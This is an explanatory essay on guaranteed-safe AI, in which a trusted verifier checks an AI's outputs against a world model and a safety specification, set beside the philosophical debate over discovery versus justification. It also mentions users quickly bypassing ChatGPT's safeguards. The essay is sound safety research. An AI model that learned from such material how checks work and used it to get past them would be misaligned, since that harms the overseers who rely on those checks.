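# Discovery and justification in guaranteed-safe AI: whether checking can reach the world model

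## Guaranteed-safe AI and the question it raises

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for using proof to make AI systems safe. An AI system may come from any process, and nobody needs to understand how it works, as long as a separate, trusted checker can show that its effects stay within agreed limits. The checker relies on a mathematical description of the world, called the world model, so the guarantee is only as good as that description. Philosophers of science have argued for most of a century over a closely related distinction, between how people find an idea and how they show that it holds, and their dispute bears on how much the checker can do.

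Mathematics provides an extreme case of the division. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of code, with no ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

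A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent proof checkers had accepted an exported copy of the argument. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. None of this required anyone to follow the argument, and hardly anyone could. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reran the checks at the University of Waterloo without an error. The accompanying guide for human readers was still a working draft, whose 265 pages reduce the hypothesis to thirteen further claims without proving any of them outright. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann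 Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge let the proof run long for fun and expects most of it to turn out unnecessary.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that this one fails on both counts. They may well be right about what mathematicians want from a proof. But their objection doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and someone who only wants to rely on the theorem just needs it to be true.

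Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone or something comes up with a hypothesis, proof or model, from the context of justification, in which argument or evidence is used to assess whether it holds. Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms in 1938, and Karl Popper held that logic is concerned only with justification.

### The three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds the same division into a scheme for AI safety. The paper criticises the way developers mostly test models, which is to try to make them misbehave. This can reveal a fault but cannot show that no fault remains. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day.

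Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want a quantitative guarantee instead of a test record, and they need three components to produce one. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how far the system, or a single output, meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally, it also produces a certificate, such as a formal proof, that lets a third party check the claim without trusting whoever made it.

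Suppose an AI controller works the inlet valve of a water tank, and the water must never stand higher than 5 metres. Once a minute the controller reads the level $h$ and sets the valve to an opening $u$ between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open). The engineers believe that a fully open valve adds 10 centimetres a minute and that the drain can only take water out. Their world model is then one line:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.1\,u_t - d_t, \qquad d_t \ge 0,$$

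where $d_t$ is whatever drains away during the minute. The specification is $h_t \le 5$ at every $t$.

The verifier then only has to prove that, at every level up to 5 metres, the controller picks an opening for which $h + 0.1u \le 5$. Below 4.9 metres, any opening will do. At 4.95 metres the valve may be at most half open, and at 5 metres it must be shut. If the controller meets this condition, a tank that is within the limit now will still be within it a minute later, so by induction a tank that starts within the limit always stays within it. This argument holds even if the controller is a neural network with millions of weights that nobody can interpret, because it depends only on which openings the network picks at which levels. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already prove guarantees of this kind for robots and drones.

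Their Definition 3.1 sets three criteria for calling a system guaranteed safe:

- The specification encodes how much risk society will accept, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. For the tank, this is where the figure of 5 metres comes from.
- The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The induction does this. A bound on the probability of failure would also qualify, and so would an estimate that converges as the computer runs longer.
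- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of allowing too much. For the tank, this is the claim that nothing except the valve can raise the water.

An appendix restates the definition formally, with a guaranteed-safe system as a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$. The policy $\pi$ is the AI's rule for acting. The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next, so it can leave some matters open, such as how much water drains in the tank model. The specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that value, which has to fall in a permissible range. Every item in the tuple is a mathematical object, and none of them expresses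 the requirement that the model cover all the relevant effects, which is the one criterion that ties the model to the actual world.

The definition requires little of the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the approach "remains agnostic" about how the "core" AI system was produced. The guarantee holds even for a system that nobody can interpret, provided the verifier and the world model together can establish that its output meets the specification. In this generation-verification split, one party produces a candidate and another decides whether to accept it. The split is attractive because a proof is usually far easier to check than to find. It also puts the AI system's history, however unclear, wholly in the context of discovery.

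### Verification, validation and adequacy

Suppose it rains when the water is at exactly 5 metres. The tank has no lid and leaves have blocked the drain, so even though the controller shuts the valve correctly, the level is 5.02 metres a minute later. The proof contains no mistake, but it is about the equation, which has no term for rain.

Verification proves something relative to a model, while validation gathers evidence that the model fits the world. The induction was verification. To validate the tank model, someone would have to time how fast the water rises with the valve open, inspect the valve after a hard winter and look up the rainfall records. They would be trying to establish the model's adequacy, which means that it matches the world closely enough, for the purpose at hand, that a guarantee proved in it also holds in reality.

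An adequate model need not be complete, or even especially accurate. The tank equation can safely leave out the temperature of the water and the ripples on its surface. If the engineers overstated the inflow, at 15 centimetres a minute instead of 10, the model would be less accurate but the guarantee would be more robust, because only a more cautious controller could pass. But the same equation would be useless for a specification about chlorine. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use.

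They also show how uncertainty about the model affects the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the tank model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99.86 per cent over a day (1,440 steps) and about 59 per cent over a year. These are lower bounds, and the true probabilities may be much higher, but they show how accurate a model has to be before a guarantee over a long period is worth much. Proof alone cannot establish $\epsilon$, because it depends on facts that someone has to find out, such as how often it rains.

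### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The levels differ in who makes the model and who vouches for it, and sometimes one changes without the other.

| Level | World model | Who makes it | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the code | Nobody | Nobody |
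| 1 | A black-box simulator | A learning algorithm, from data | Its record of predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | A learning algorithm | Agreement with models that scientists have made |
| 3 | One or more explicit causal models | People, possibly with machine learning | Human experts, who audit the whole of it |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law | People or machines | The proof, plus the evidence for the laws |
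| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | Nobody | Nobody needs to |

At Level 0, the tank's controller has only trained on past data. If those data come from a dry year, the controller depends on dry weather, and nobody has written that down.

A black-box simulator (Level 1) would be a neural network that predicts the next water level from earlier ones. Machine-learning researchers often mean something like this by "world model". In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a model can predict plausible observations and still be too imprecise to base decisions on. For example, a typical error of 3 centimetres would be excellent in a forecast of the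 tank's level but too large for deciding what to do when the water stands at 4.98 metres.

Systems at Level 2 produce explicit causal models, which set out what influences what and with what probability. One can test such a system by checking whether it assigns enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. For a tank, these could be the textbook equations of hydraulics. The test is less useful where no trusted model exists, which is where a machine-made model would be most useful.

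At Level 3, experts read the world model itself, though its maker can be the same as at Level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues consider having large language models write world models as probabilistic programs, and they place the result at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far anyone audits it. The same program can therefore move up the scale through further auditing, which makes the ranking from 2 to 4 largely a ranking of justifications.

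A sound abstraction (Level 4) is a simplified model that allows everything the underlying physics allows, and possibly more. A proof can show that the simplified model is sound relative to the physics, but the evidence for the physics itself is experimental. Dalrymple and colleagues think this evidence is good enough, since the known gaps, such as quantum gravity, seem irrelevant to present AI systems. They concede in a footnote that even perfect physics would leave some safety questions open. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone. Similarly, nobody can deduce from the laws of hydraulics whether a neighbour has left a hose running into the tank.

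Few such models exist. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a less ambitious route, in which an agent learns a predictive model and builds a symbolic abstraction of it as it goes, with measurable error.

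Level 5 uses no world model, so its guarantees must hold in every possible world. This makes it possible to verify how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, but most of what people want from a safety guarantee concerns outcomes. For example, one can verify that a controller never orders a valve open when the gauge reads 5 metres, because that claim concerns only readings and orders, but not that the water never passes 5 metres, because in some possible worlds rain raises it above that level.

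Models that engineers write by hand, like the tank equation, are hard to place on this scale. Dalrymple and colleagues put them at Level 4 or 5 and cite work on aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. That seems too high for an equation that nobody has derived from anything. They doubt that people could write an accurate enough model by hand for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. They expect that a machine will have to produce the model too in those cases.

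### What the checker cannot compare

Even in mathematics, a proof checker does not check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and any $n \ge 3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Trying to prove it would reveal the mistake, since no proof of a false statement will compile. Lean would not reveal the mistake if the formal statement were true but different from the intended one. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's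 main theorem.

To translate a mathematical text faithfully into Lean, one must settle what the text means. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no algorithm could do this in general for ambiguous texts. They also find that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in the written paper. This mismatch does not weaken the Lean proof, but it means that the Lean proof does not support the written one.

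The comparison was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement was already in Lean's standard mathematical library, and number theorists could read it and compare it with a sentence they all understood. For the tank, somebody has to compare an equation with pipes, weather and a valve. For an AI that acts in the world economy, they would have to compare a far larger model, probably built by another machine, with the behaviour of millions of people. The verifier checks the AI's output against the world model, which leaves open what anyone can check the world model against.

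## The distinction between finding an idea and justifying it

Under the guaranteed-safe scheme, one can accept a controller without asking where it came from. In contrast, according to *Discovery, logic of* (Nickles, 1998), the early modern natural philosophers Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton thought the strongest justification for a scientific claim was that it had been generated by the correct method. That view was losing support by the middle of the nineteenth century. Most philosophers of science now separate a claim's origin from its merits in some way, but they disagree about exactly what they are separating.

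### Methods meant to find and prove at once

In Bacon's method, an investigator who wanted to know what heat is would first make tables of cases in which heat is present and similar cases in which it is absent, then compare them and refine the result with further trials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon expected these steps to lead to the general property behind the cases. According to an older version of the entry, the steps also have "probative force", meaning that following them also secured the conclusion. Newton similarly wanted to derive propositions from phenomena. He thought this made them more secure than propositions that people accept because their consequences turn out to be true.

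Christiaan Huygens, Newton's contemporary, took the approach that Newton thought less secure. He held that we establish a proposition by working out what follows from it and comparing that with what we observe. Suppose an engineer wants to know how fast a fully open valve fills the water tank. If she followed Bacon or Newton, she would time many fillings and derive a rate of 10 centimetres a minute from the records, and the derivation would be her evidence. If she followed Huygens, she could take a guess of 10 centimetres a minute from any source, work out that the water must then rise 3 metres in half an hour with the drain shut, and see whether it does.

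William Whewell, who published his *Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* in 1840, divided discovery into three elements:

- The happy thought is the new idea itself. Whewell believed that nobody can trace its origin and that no maxims inevitably lead to it. But he did not think it was pure luck, because only a prepared mind will notice what an accident has to offer. He compared the accident to the spark that fires a gun already loaded and aimed.
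- Colligation means binding facts together under a general conception. For example, the idea that the moon raises the tides binds together the times of high water in many harbours. Investigators go back and forth at this stage, making the facts more exact and the idea clearer.
- Verification shows that the result accounts for the known facts and predicts new ones. Ideally, it also explains phenomena that an independently found hypothesis explains.

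Whewell's "happy thought" can arise in any way, but in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy account, a properly done colligation lends support to its result before any test. Whewell therefore kept part of the old idea that a good method of finding a claim is also a reason to believe it.

In *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?* (1980), the philosopher Larry Laudan examined why philosophers stopped looking for one method that would both find ideas and justify them. Aufrecht's *Values in Science* (2010) summarises his answer as a dispute between two camps. "Generators" thought that a claim earns belief through the way people derive it, while "consequentialists" thought that it does so through the success of its predictions. Two changes favoured the consequentialists.

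One change was that scientists began to look for complicated theories, such as ones about invisible particles. A rule might lead from observations of several gases to the law that all gases expand when heated, but it is much harder to imagine a rule that leads from the same observations to such a theory.

The other change was that people stopped expecting certainty from science. Testing a theory by its consequences can't provide certainty, because a theory that nobody has thought of might make the same predictions. People who expected certainty therefore had a reason to want a method of generating theories that would guarantee its results. Once they accepted that such methods are fallible too, the methods lost their main advantage, and the logic of discovery became, in Laudan's words, "redundant and supernumerary".

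Lugg (1984), in *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, doubts that the history was so neat. John Herschel and Whewell were among the first to stress that one can judge a theory without knowing how anyone came by it, yet both also defended forms of induction they took to be infallible, so in their case giving up certainty can't be what led them to separate discovery from justification. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also softens the contrast between the camps, reporting that people advanced consequentialist ideas throughout the eighteenth century and that the early methodologists claimed only "moral certainty" for their results.

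These objections weaken Laudan's chronology more than the reasoning he describes. If a method can't guarantee that its results are correct, someone has to test them, and the more conclusive the test is, the less the method's reputation can add to the case for them.

### Reichenbach and Popper

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) starts from the point that actual thinking is not much like logic. He describes it as vague, fluctuating and prone to skip whole groups of steps that a complete argument would need. He concludes that no theory of knowledge could be logically complete and also match what goes on in people's heads.

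Reichenbach left the study of actual thinking to psychology and gave philosophy a substitute to work on, which he called a rational reconstruction, a term he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A rational reconstruction keeps the beginning and end of a train of thought but replaces the real steps between them with justifiable ones. Reichenbach compared the difference between actual thinking and its reconstruction to the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. He introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" to mark this distinction.

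A "postulate of correspondence" binds the reconstruction to what the thinker meant. Suppose the tank engineer arrived at her equation by picturing a bath. The reconstruction would leave out the bath and supply a step she skipped, that water comes in equally fast at every level. That step may be wrong if the inlet is under water, because deeper water pushes back harder. The reconstruction would have to include the step even if it is wrong, and a reader could then find the mistake.

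A Lean proof does not have to correspond to anyone's thinking in this way, as the mismatch over the Navier–Stokes result showed. Someone who only wants a guarantee does not need this correspondence.

Popper had drawn a similar line four years earlier, in the German edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). In *The Problem of Induction*, in the opening pages of the English edition, Popper (1959) borrows a legal distinction from Immanuel Kant between questions of fact and questions of validity. How a new idea occurs to someone, whether it is a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a question of fact that may interest psychologists. Questions of validity concern whether a statement can be justified, whether it is testable, and whether it contradicts other statements. Popper holds that the logic of knowledge deals only with questions of validity.

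Popper goes further than Reichenbach about the first stage, writing that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". He thinks every discovery contains an irrational element or a creative intuition, and he quotes Albert Einstein to the same effect. He refuses to reconstruct the inspiration rationally, and would at most accept a reconstruction of the later tests as a "logical skeleton" of the procedure.

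The tests are deductive. The scientist derives conclusions from the new idea and checks that they agree with one another. She asks whether the theory has empirical content or is a tautology, and whether it would be an advance on existing theories. Finally, she compares its predictions with experimental results, especially the predictions that the current theory contradicts. A false prediction refutes the theory, but a true one means only that nobody has yet found a reason to discard it.

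Popper and Reichenbach disagreed about what justification can achieve. Reichenbach based science on induction, which he thought could make theories probable. Popper replied that any principle of induction would itself need a justification. It can't be a truth of logic, or there would be no problem of induction. If people learn it from experience, they learn it by induction, which requires a further principle, and so on without end. Claiming that theories are probable rather than true doesn't help, because that claim also requires a principle of induction. If Popper is right, no series of successful tests can show that a world model is even probably correct.

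Still, both of them put the origin of a theory outside its assessment, so one can accept that separation without settling whether induction works.

### Several distinctions under one name

In 1987 the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene published an analysis that Aufrecht considers the most authoritative on the subject. It lists seven versions of the distinction. Four of them are easy to confuse, even in a single case such as Einstein's theory of relativity:

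- Two successive stages: Einstein thought of the theory first, and physicists tested it afterwards.
- Two kinds of process: connecting station clocks with the nature of time is something that happened in Einstein's thinking, while working out whether the evidence supports the theory has to follow norms of good reasoning. Einstein could have done both on the same afternoon.
- Two kinds of question: one can ask how Einstein came to accept the theory, and one can ask whether it is justified.
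- Two academic disciplines: historians, psychologists and sociologists study the discovery, and philosophers study the justification.

The other three versions contrast empirical with logical factors, influences from outside science with those inside it, and a descriptive with a normative perspective.

The version of the distinction that assigns discovery and justification to different disciplines had the greatest effect on academic life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts that, for most of the twentieth century, philosophers of science mostly took it to mean that they should not study discovery. But this division of labour doesn't follow from the difference between asking how an idea was found and asking whether it is justified. A philosopher could study both questions, and someone who wants to know whether a tank will overflow needs only the answer to the second.

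Hoyningen-Huene returned to the subject in *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2006) and proposed a "lean" version of the distinction that he believed nobody had ever attacked. It separates two perspectives, one for describing what happened in science, including what scientists claimed, and one for evaluating whether those claims hold up.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't seem to be the one Reichenbach had in mind. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, shows that Reichenbach gave philosophy three tasks. The descriptive task is to build the rational reconstruction, the critical task is to judge whether it is valid and reliable, and the advisory task is to help scientists with choices that evidence can't settle, such as which system of measurement to use. Reichenbach introduces his two contexts while explaining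 the descriptive task. On Aufrecht's reading, the context of justification is therefore the reconstruction, including any mistakes in it, and philosophers judge it afterwards. *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* also points out that Reichenbach does not call his distinction normative.

Laudan instead argues that, for Reichenbach, a reconstruction includes only what bears on the truth or falsity of a hypothesis. The two readings are closer than they look, since a philosopher can select the steps that bear on truth and then find that one of them is a mistake. But Aufrecht's reading better explains why Reichenbach needed a separate critical task.

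### Kuhn's objection and the replies

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) led many philosophers to give up the distinction. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared body of laws, assumptions, values and model solutions. Their standards for a good theory come from the paradigm, which is also part of the historical situation in which new theories arise. If so, nobody can evaluate a theory in complete isolation from its history.

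Kuhn also doubted that discoveries have a definite moment at which testing could begin. His example was oxygen, which he says had not been discovered before 1774 but had been by 1777. Even before 1774, Antoine Lavoisier had noticed that something was wrong with phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained the gas by heating solids, but Scheele's work stayed unpublished until after 1777 and Priestley did not recognise a new kind of gas. Lavoisier presented the oxygen theory of combustion in 1777, but he took oxygen to be a "principle of acidity", not an element. Kuhn considers each of these steps only part of the discovery.

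Later historians have added cases, such as Friedrich Steinle's study of Charles Dufay, which Aufrecht describes. Dufay worked out in the eighteenth century that there are two kinds of electricity. He varied his experiments systematically and had to form new concepts to describe the results, so he was judging his ideas while still developing them. Steinle concludes that justification can be separate from origin only while the conceptual framework stays fixed. According to Aufrecht, Kuhn similarly thought that versions of the distinction hold during normal science but break down in a revolution, when the framework changes.

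Defenders reply that the objection confuses how scientists work with what makes their conclusions sound. The tradition that Hempel's *Scientific Rationality* calls analytic empiricism treats the methodology of science as similar to formal logic. A logician can judge whether an argument is valid without knowing what its author was thinking, and a methodologist can likewise set aside the psychology and history of science. Hoyningen-Huene replies that the two questions remain different even if the same person works on both at once. He thinks Kuhn's attack on the contrast between empirical and logical factors leaves the lean distinction intact.

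Theodore Arabatzis, a critic of the distinction, accepts that one can still distinguish how a hypothesis first arose from the final form of its justification. He argues from the history of the electron that discovery and justification are "inextricably linked", but this follows almost automatically from his use of "discovery" to mean a success, so that nobody can discover something that doesn't exist.

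The defenders make the stronger case about mixed processes. Even if Dufay's notebooks alternated between guessing and testing on every page, a reader could still ask whether the last page gives good evidence for two kinds of electricity. The defenders answer Kuhn's point about standards less well. A logician can ignore history because the rules of logic are already in place, but in a scientific revolution people disagree about what the rules should be.

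### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the dispute concerns three separate claims:

- (a) The origin of an idea does not bear on its validity.
- (b) No method produces good ideas.
- (c) Finding comes first and testing afterwards.

Popper held all three claims. He mocked the opposite of (a) as "proof by pedigree", he denied that there is a logical method of having ideas, and he wrote that scientists can test a hypothesis "only after it has been advanced". Others accepted only some of the claims.

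| | (a) Origin does not bear on validity | (b) No method produces good ideas | (c) Finding first, testing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon | No: the right method is itself the proof | No | No |
| Whewell | In part: a good colligation lends support | Yes, for the happy thought | In part: colligation goes back and forth |
| Reichenbach | Yes | No | Not part of his distinction |
| Popper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
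| Kuhn | Yes, while the paradigm is stable | Yes, in that no rules of discovery yield justified claims | No |

Later defenders of a logic of discovery attacked claim (b), but how strong that claim is depends on what "method" means. Most of these defenders agree with Popper that there is no method for deriving new hypotheses mechanically from data. They disagree with him about looser patterns of good reasoning, such as Norwood Russell Hanson's abduction, which leads from a surprising fact to a hypothesis worth proposing, or the heuristic search that Herbert Simon studied with computer programs.

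None of the three claims entails another, as a few examples show.

Claim (a) can be true where (b) is false. Reichenbach was notorious for dismissing discovery, yet he also championed the "straight rule" of induction, which is plainly a technique for discovering regularities. Laudan finds this odd, but it isn't inconsistent. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 days, the rule yields the hypothesis that it rains on 30 per cent of days in general. That figure fits the records equally well whether a clerk calculated it or saw it in a dream.

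For the converse, suppose a mechanic can tell what is wrong with an engine by listening to it. She can't explain how she does it and nobody has managed to learn it from her, so (b) holds for her guesses. But 19 out of 20 of her guesses have been right, which is a good reason to believe the next one, so (a) fails.

The same mechanic shows that (c) does not entail (a). She names the fault before she opens the engine, and her record still counts if what she sees inside is ambiguous. A proof written in Lean shows that (a) does not entail (c). Its author might run the checker every few lines and change the argument whenever it reports an error. Finding and testing would then alternate hundreds of times, but whether the finished proof compiles would not depend on how many errors came before.

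As for (b) and (c), suppose a computer uses the standard formula to fit a straight line to Monday's readings from the tank, and the engineers then test the line against Tuesday's readings. Testing comes after finding, even though the computer found the line by a method. In Whewell's colligation, by contrast, no rule produces the happy thought, and the investigator keeps adjusting it to the facts while developing it, so finding and testing overlap.

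The mechanic example also shows that (a) is too strong. Who made the guess doesn't affect whether the engine has a cracked valve, but it does affect how confident her customer should be, at least until someone opens the engine and sees the valve. The defensible version of (a) is that an idea's origin adds nothing once a check has settled the matter, though it can still be evidence where checks are incomplete.

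### What a policy of checking outputs needs

Accepting whatever passes a trusted check requires (a), in the version just given. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis would not have settled the question if a proof could pass every check and still be doubtful because a machine found it. The induction for the tank would hold even for a controller that someone had trained to cause floods, as long as it kept to the permitted openings.

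The policy of verifying controllers works whether or not there is a method for producing good ones. If there is none, the AI can propose many bad controllers and the verifier will reject them, which wastes computing time but does no harm. Having a method would reduce the number of rejections. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues can remain agnostic about how the AI system was produced.

It doesn't need (c) either. An AI system may consult the verifier any number of times while designing a controller, just as the author of a Lean proof does. The final check only has to cover the version of the controller that will run. If an engineer changes a line of code afterwards, the old certificate doesn't apply to the new version, even if finding and testing were kept carefully apart.

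But (a) is safest where the standard of judgement stays fixed, as Kuhn and Steinle argued. In guaranteed-safe AI, that standard consists of the specification and the world model. While the verifier checks the tank's controller, the equation and the 5-metre limit stay fixed, so the controller's history is irrelevant. A new world model changes the standard itself. Its makers decide which quantities to include, and a test that uses only those quantities can miss something they left out.

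Aufrecht also discusses a similar point that the feminist philosopher of science Kathleen Okruhlik made about scientific theories. Scientists choose among the theories they have, so an assumption that all of them share will survive even a perfectly fair choice. Her example is research on spatial ability, in which the competing theories named different causes but all assumed that men have more of it and that the cause is biological. This doesn't refute (a), because a theory's origin still doesn't decide whether it beats its rivals. But a shared assumption does affect how good the winning theory is. If every model proposed for the tank leaves out rain, choosing the best one will not protect the tank from a storm.

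## Hanson and reasons for proposing a hypothesis

If every model proposed for the tank leaves out rain, somebody has to propose one that includes it. Popper thought logic could not help with this, because there is no logical method of having ideas. The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson partly disagreed, arguing in works from 1958 to 1965 that a scientist can have good reasons for proposing a hypothesis before she has good reasons for believing it, and that philosophers should study those reasons too.

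### Reasons for suggesting and reasons for accepting

In *The Idea of a Logic of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) quotes Popper and Reichenbach as representatives of the approved view. He thought they had produced only a "Logic of the Finished Research Report", because they explained how scientists defend a hypothesis they already have but said almost nothing about the circumstances in which someone first proposes it. Hanson distinguishes reasons for accepting a hypothesis, which are reasons to think it true, from reasons for suggesting it, which make it seem a plausible kind of conjecture.

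Hanson set out the reasoning behind a suggestion in three lines, which run roughly as follows:

1. Someone comes across a surprising phenomenon.
2. The phenomenon would not be surprising if a hypothesis of a certain kind were true, because it would then follow as a matter of course.
3. Therefore there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that kind.

Neptune is one of Hanson's examples. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. An unseen planet would explain this, so Urbain Leverrier calculated where it would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune near there. Leverrier later used the same reasoning to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but this time the unseen planet, called Vulcan, did not exist. He had a good reason to propose a planet in both cases, and astronomers could find out which proposal was right only by searching.

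The pattern goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it abduction or retroduction and placed it beside deduction and induction. All three combine a rule (rain raises the level of an open tank), a case (it rained last night) and a result (the level rose). Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, and is the only one that guarantees its conclusion. Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case (the level rose, so perhaps it rained). Peirce came to treat abduction as a method of discovering new ideas. The philosopher Arthur Burks asks whether such a method can count as inference, since invention looks like the work of genius and therefore a subject for psychology.

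Herbert Feigl raised a related doubt about Hanson's distinction, arguing that reasons for suggesting a hypothesis and reasons for accepting it were of the same type, and that someone making a first guess has less data and theory to go on. Hanson weakened his position, and by 1965 he was calling his own earlier account, along with Aristotle's and Peirce's, "vague, ambiguous and even incoherent". He no longer claimed that there were special reasons for suggesting one exact hypothesis, only that a scientist can have reasons to expect the right hypothesis to be of a certain kind. Matthew Lund, who edited the second edition of Hanson's *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays*, describes a gradual shift from a method for producing good hypotheses to an analysis of what makes a hypothesis plausible.

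Hanson's example of a kind is the inverse-square law of gravitation. To keep a body on a circle of radius $r$ with period $T$ takes a force proportional to $r/T^2$, a result due to Huygens. According to Kepler's third law, $T^2$ is proportional to $r^3$ for the planets. Together these give

$$F \propto \frac{r}{T^2} \propto \frac{r}{r^3} = \frac{1}{r^2}.$$

Hanson argues that Newton could therefore have given good reasons in 1665, 22 years before he published his theory, for expecting an inverse-square law. The example works, but it also supports Feigl, because a derivation from two well-supported laws is evidence that the force follows an inverse-square law. The difference in kind is clearer when a reason for working on a hypothesis isn't evidence for it, for example when the reason is that an afternoon's work would settle whether it is true.

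### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

Hanson's best-known example, from *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), is Johannes Kepler's conclusion that Mars moves in an ellipse. In terms of the three lines, Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars were surprising because they fitted no circular orbit, but they would follow as a matter of course from an elliptical one.

Peirce had also used Kepler as an example. In *§10. Kinds of Reasoning* he describes an earlier step in Kepler's work. Kepler noticed that the line joining the nearest and farthest points of Mars's orbit was not parallel to the same line for the earth's orbit, and inferred that the two lines probably crossed in the sun. If so, the orbits would be simpler to describe from the sun than from anywhere else. Astronomers had been using observations of Mars from times when it stood opposite the "mean sun", a calculated average position. Kepler's conjecture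 was vague and left the shape of the orbit open, but it gave him a reason to use observations from times when Mars stood opposite the real sun instead.

Andrew Lugg argued in 1985 that Kepler did not reach the ellipse the way Hanson describes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement with him. Kepler's route was certainly less direct than three lines suggest. According to Whewell, Kepler was already struggling to replace an earlier hypothesis when the astronomer David Fabricius wrote that it made some distances too short. Kepler saw where the error lay only when he noticed that certain numbers coincided, which woke him "as if from sleep". He had also considered the ellipse before and rejected it. He came back to it when he realised that he had to accept or reject it together with an idea he already favoured, that the planet swings towards and away from the sun.

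Bosworth (1986), in *The Revolutionary General*, defends Hanson by arguing that philosophers reconstruct a scientist's reasoning where the record of it ends. This is a fair defence for Bosworth's own example, Kepler's third law, which Kepler announced without explanation. It is weaker for the ellipse, because Kepler wrote at length about how he reached it.

Lugg went further and concluded that philosophers' conceptual inquiries add nothing to historians' factual ones, but this doesn't follow from Hanson's mistakes about Kepler. Hanson's schema can still help to show whether Kepler had good reason to return to the ellipse, even if Kepler never reasoned in that order. Hanson can no longer claim, though, to have described how the discovery came about.

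### Pursuit as a stage of its own

Gilbert Harman objected that the schema is too permissive, because a surprising fact usually has many possible explanations. Hanson's own examples illustrate the problem. He points out that consistent premises lead only to consistent conclusions, but someone who works backwards from a conclusion may arrive at premises that contradict each other. "John is male" follows from both "John is a bachelor" and "John is a married uncle". Similarly, the law of refraction, which fixes how sharply light bends when it enters water, followed both from a wave theory in which light slows down there and from a particle theory in which it speeds up.

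Hanson's examples show, as he intended, that looking for an explanation is a different task from drawing out consequences. They also show why he needed further criteria. One can reply to Harman that the schema only recommends a hypothesis for further work, and that several rivals can deserve further work at once. But nobody has time to pursue them all. Hanson mentioned analogy, symmetry, simplicity and elegance as guides, but he did not work out how much any of them should count.

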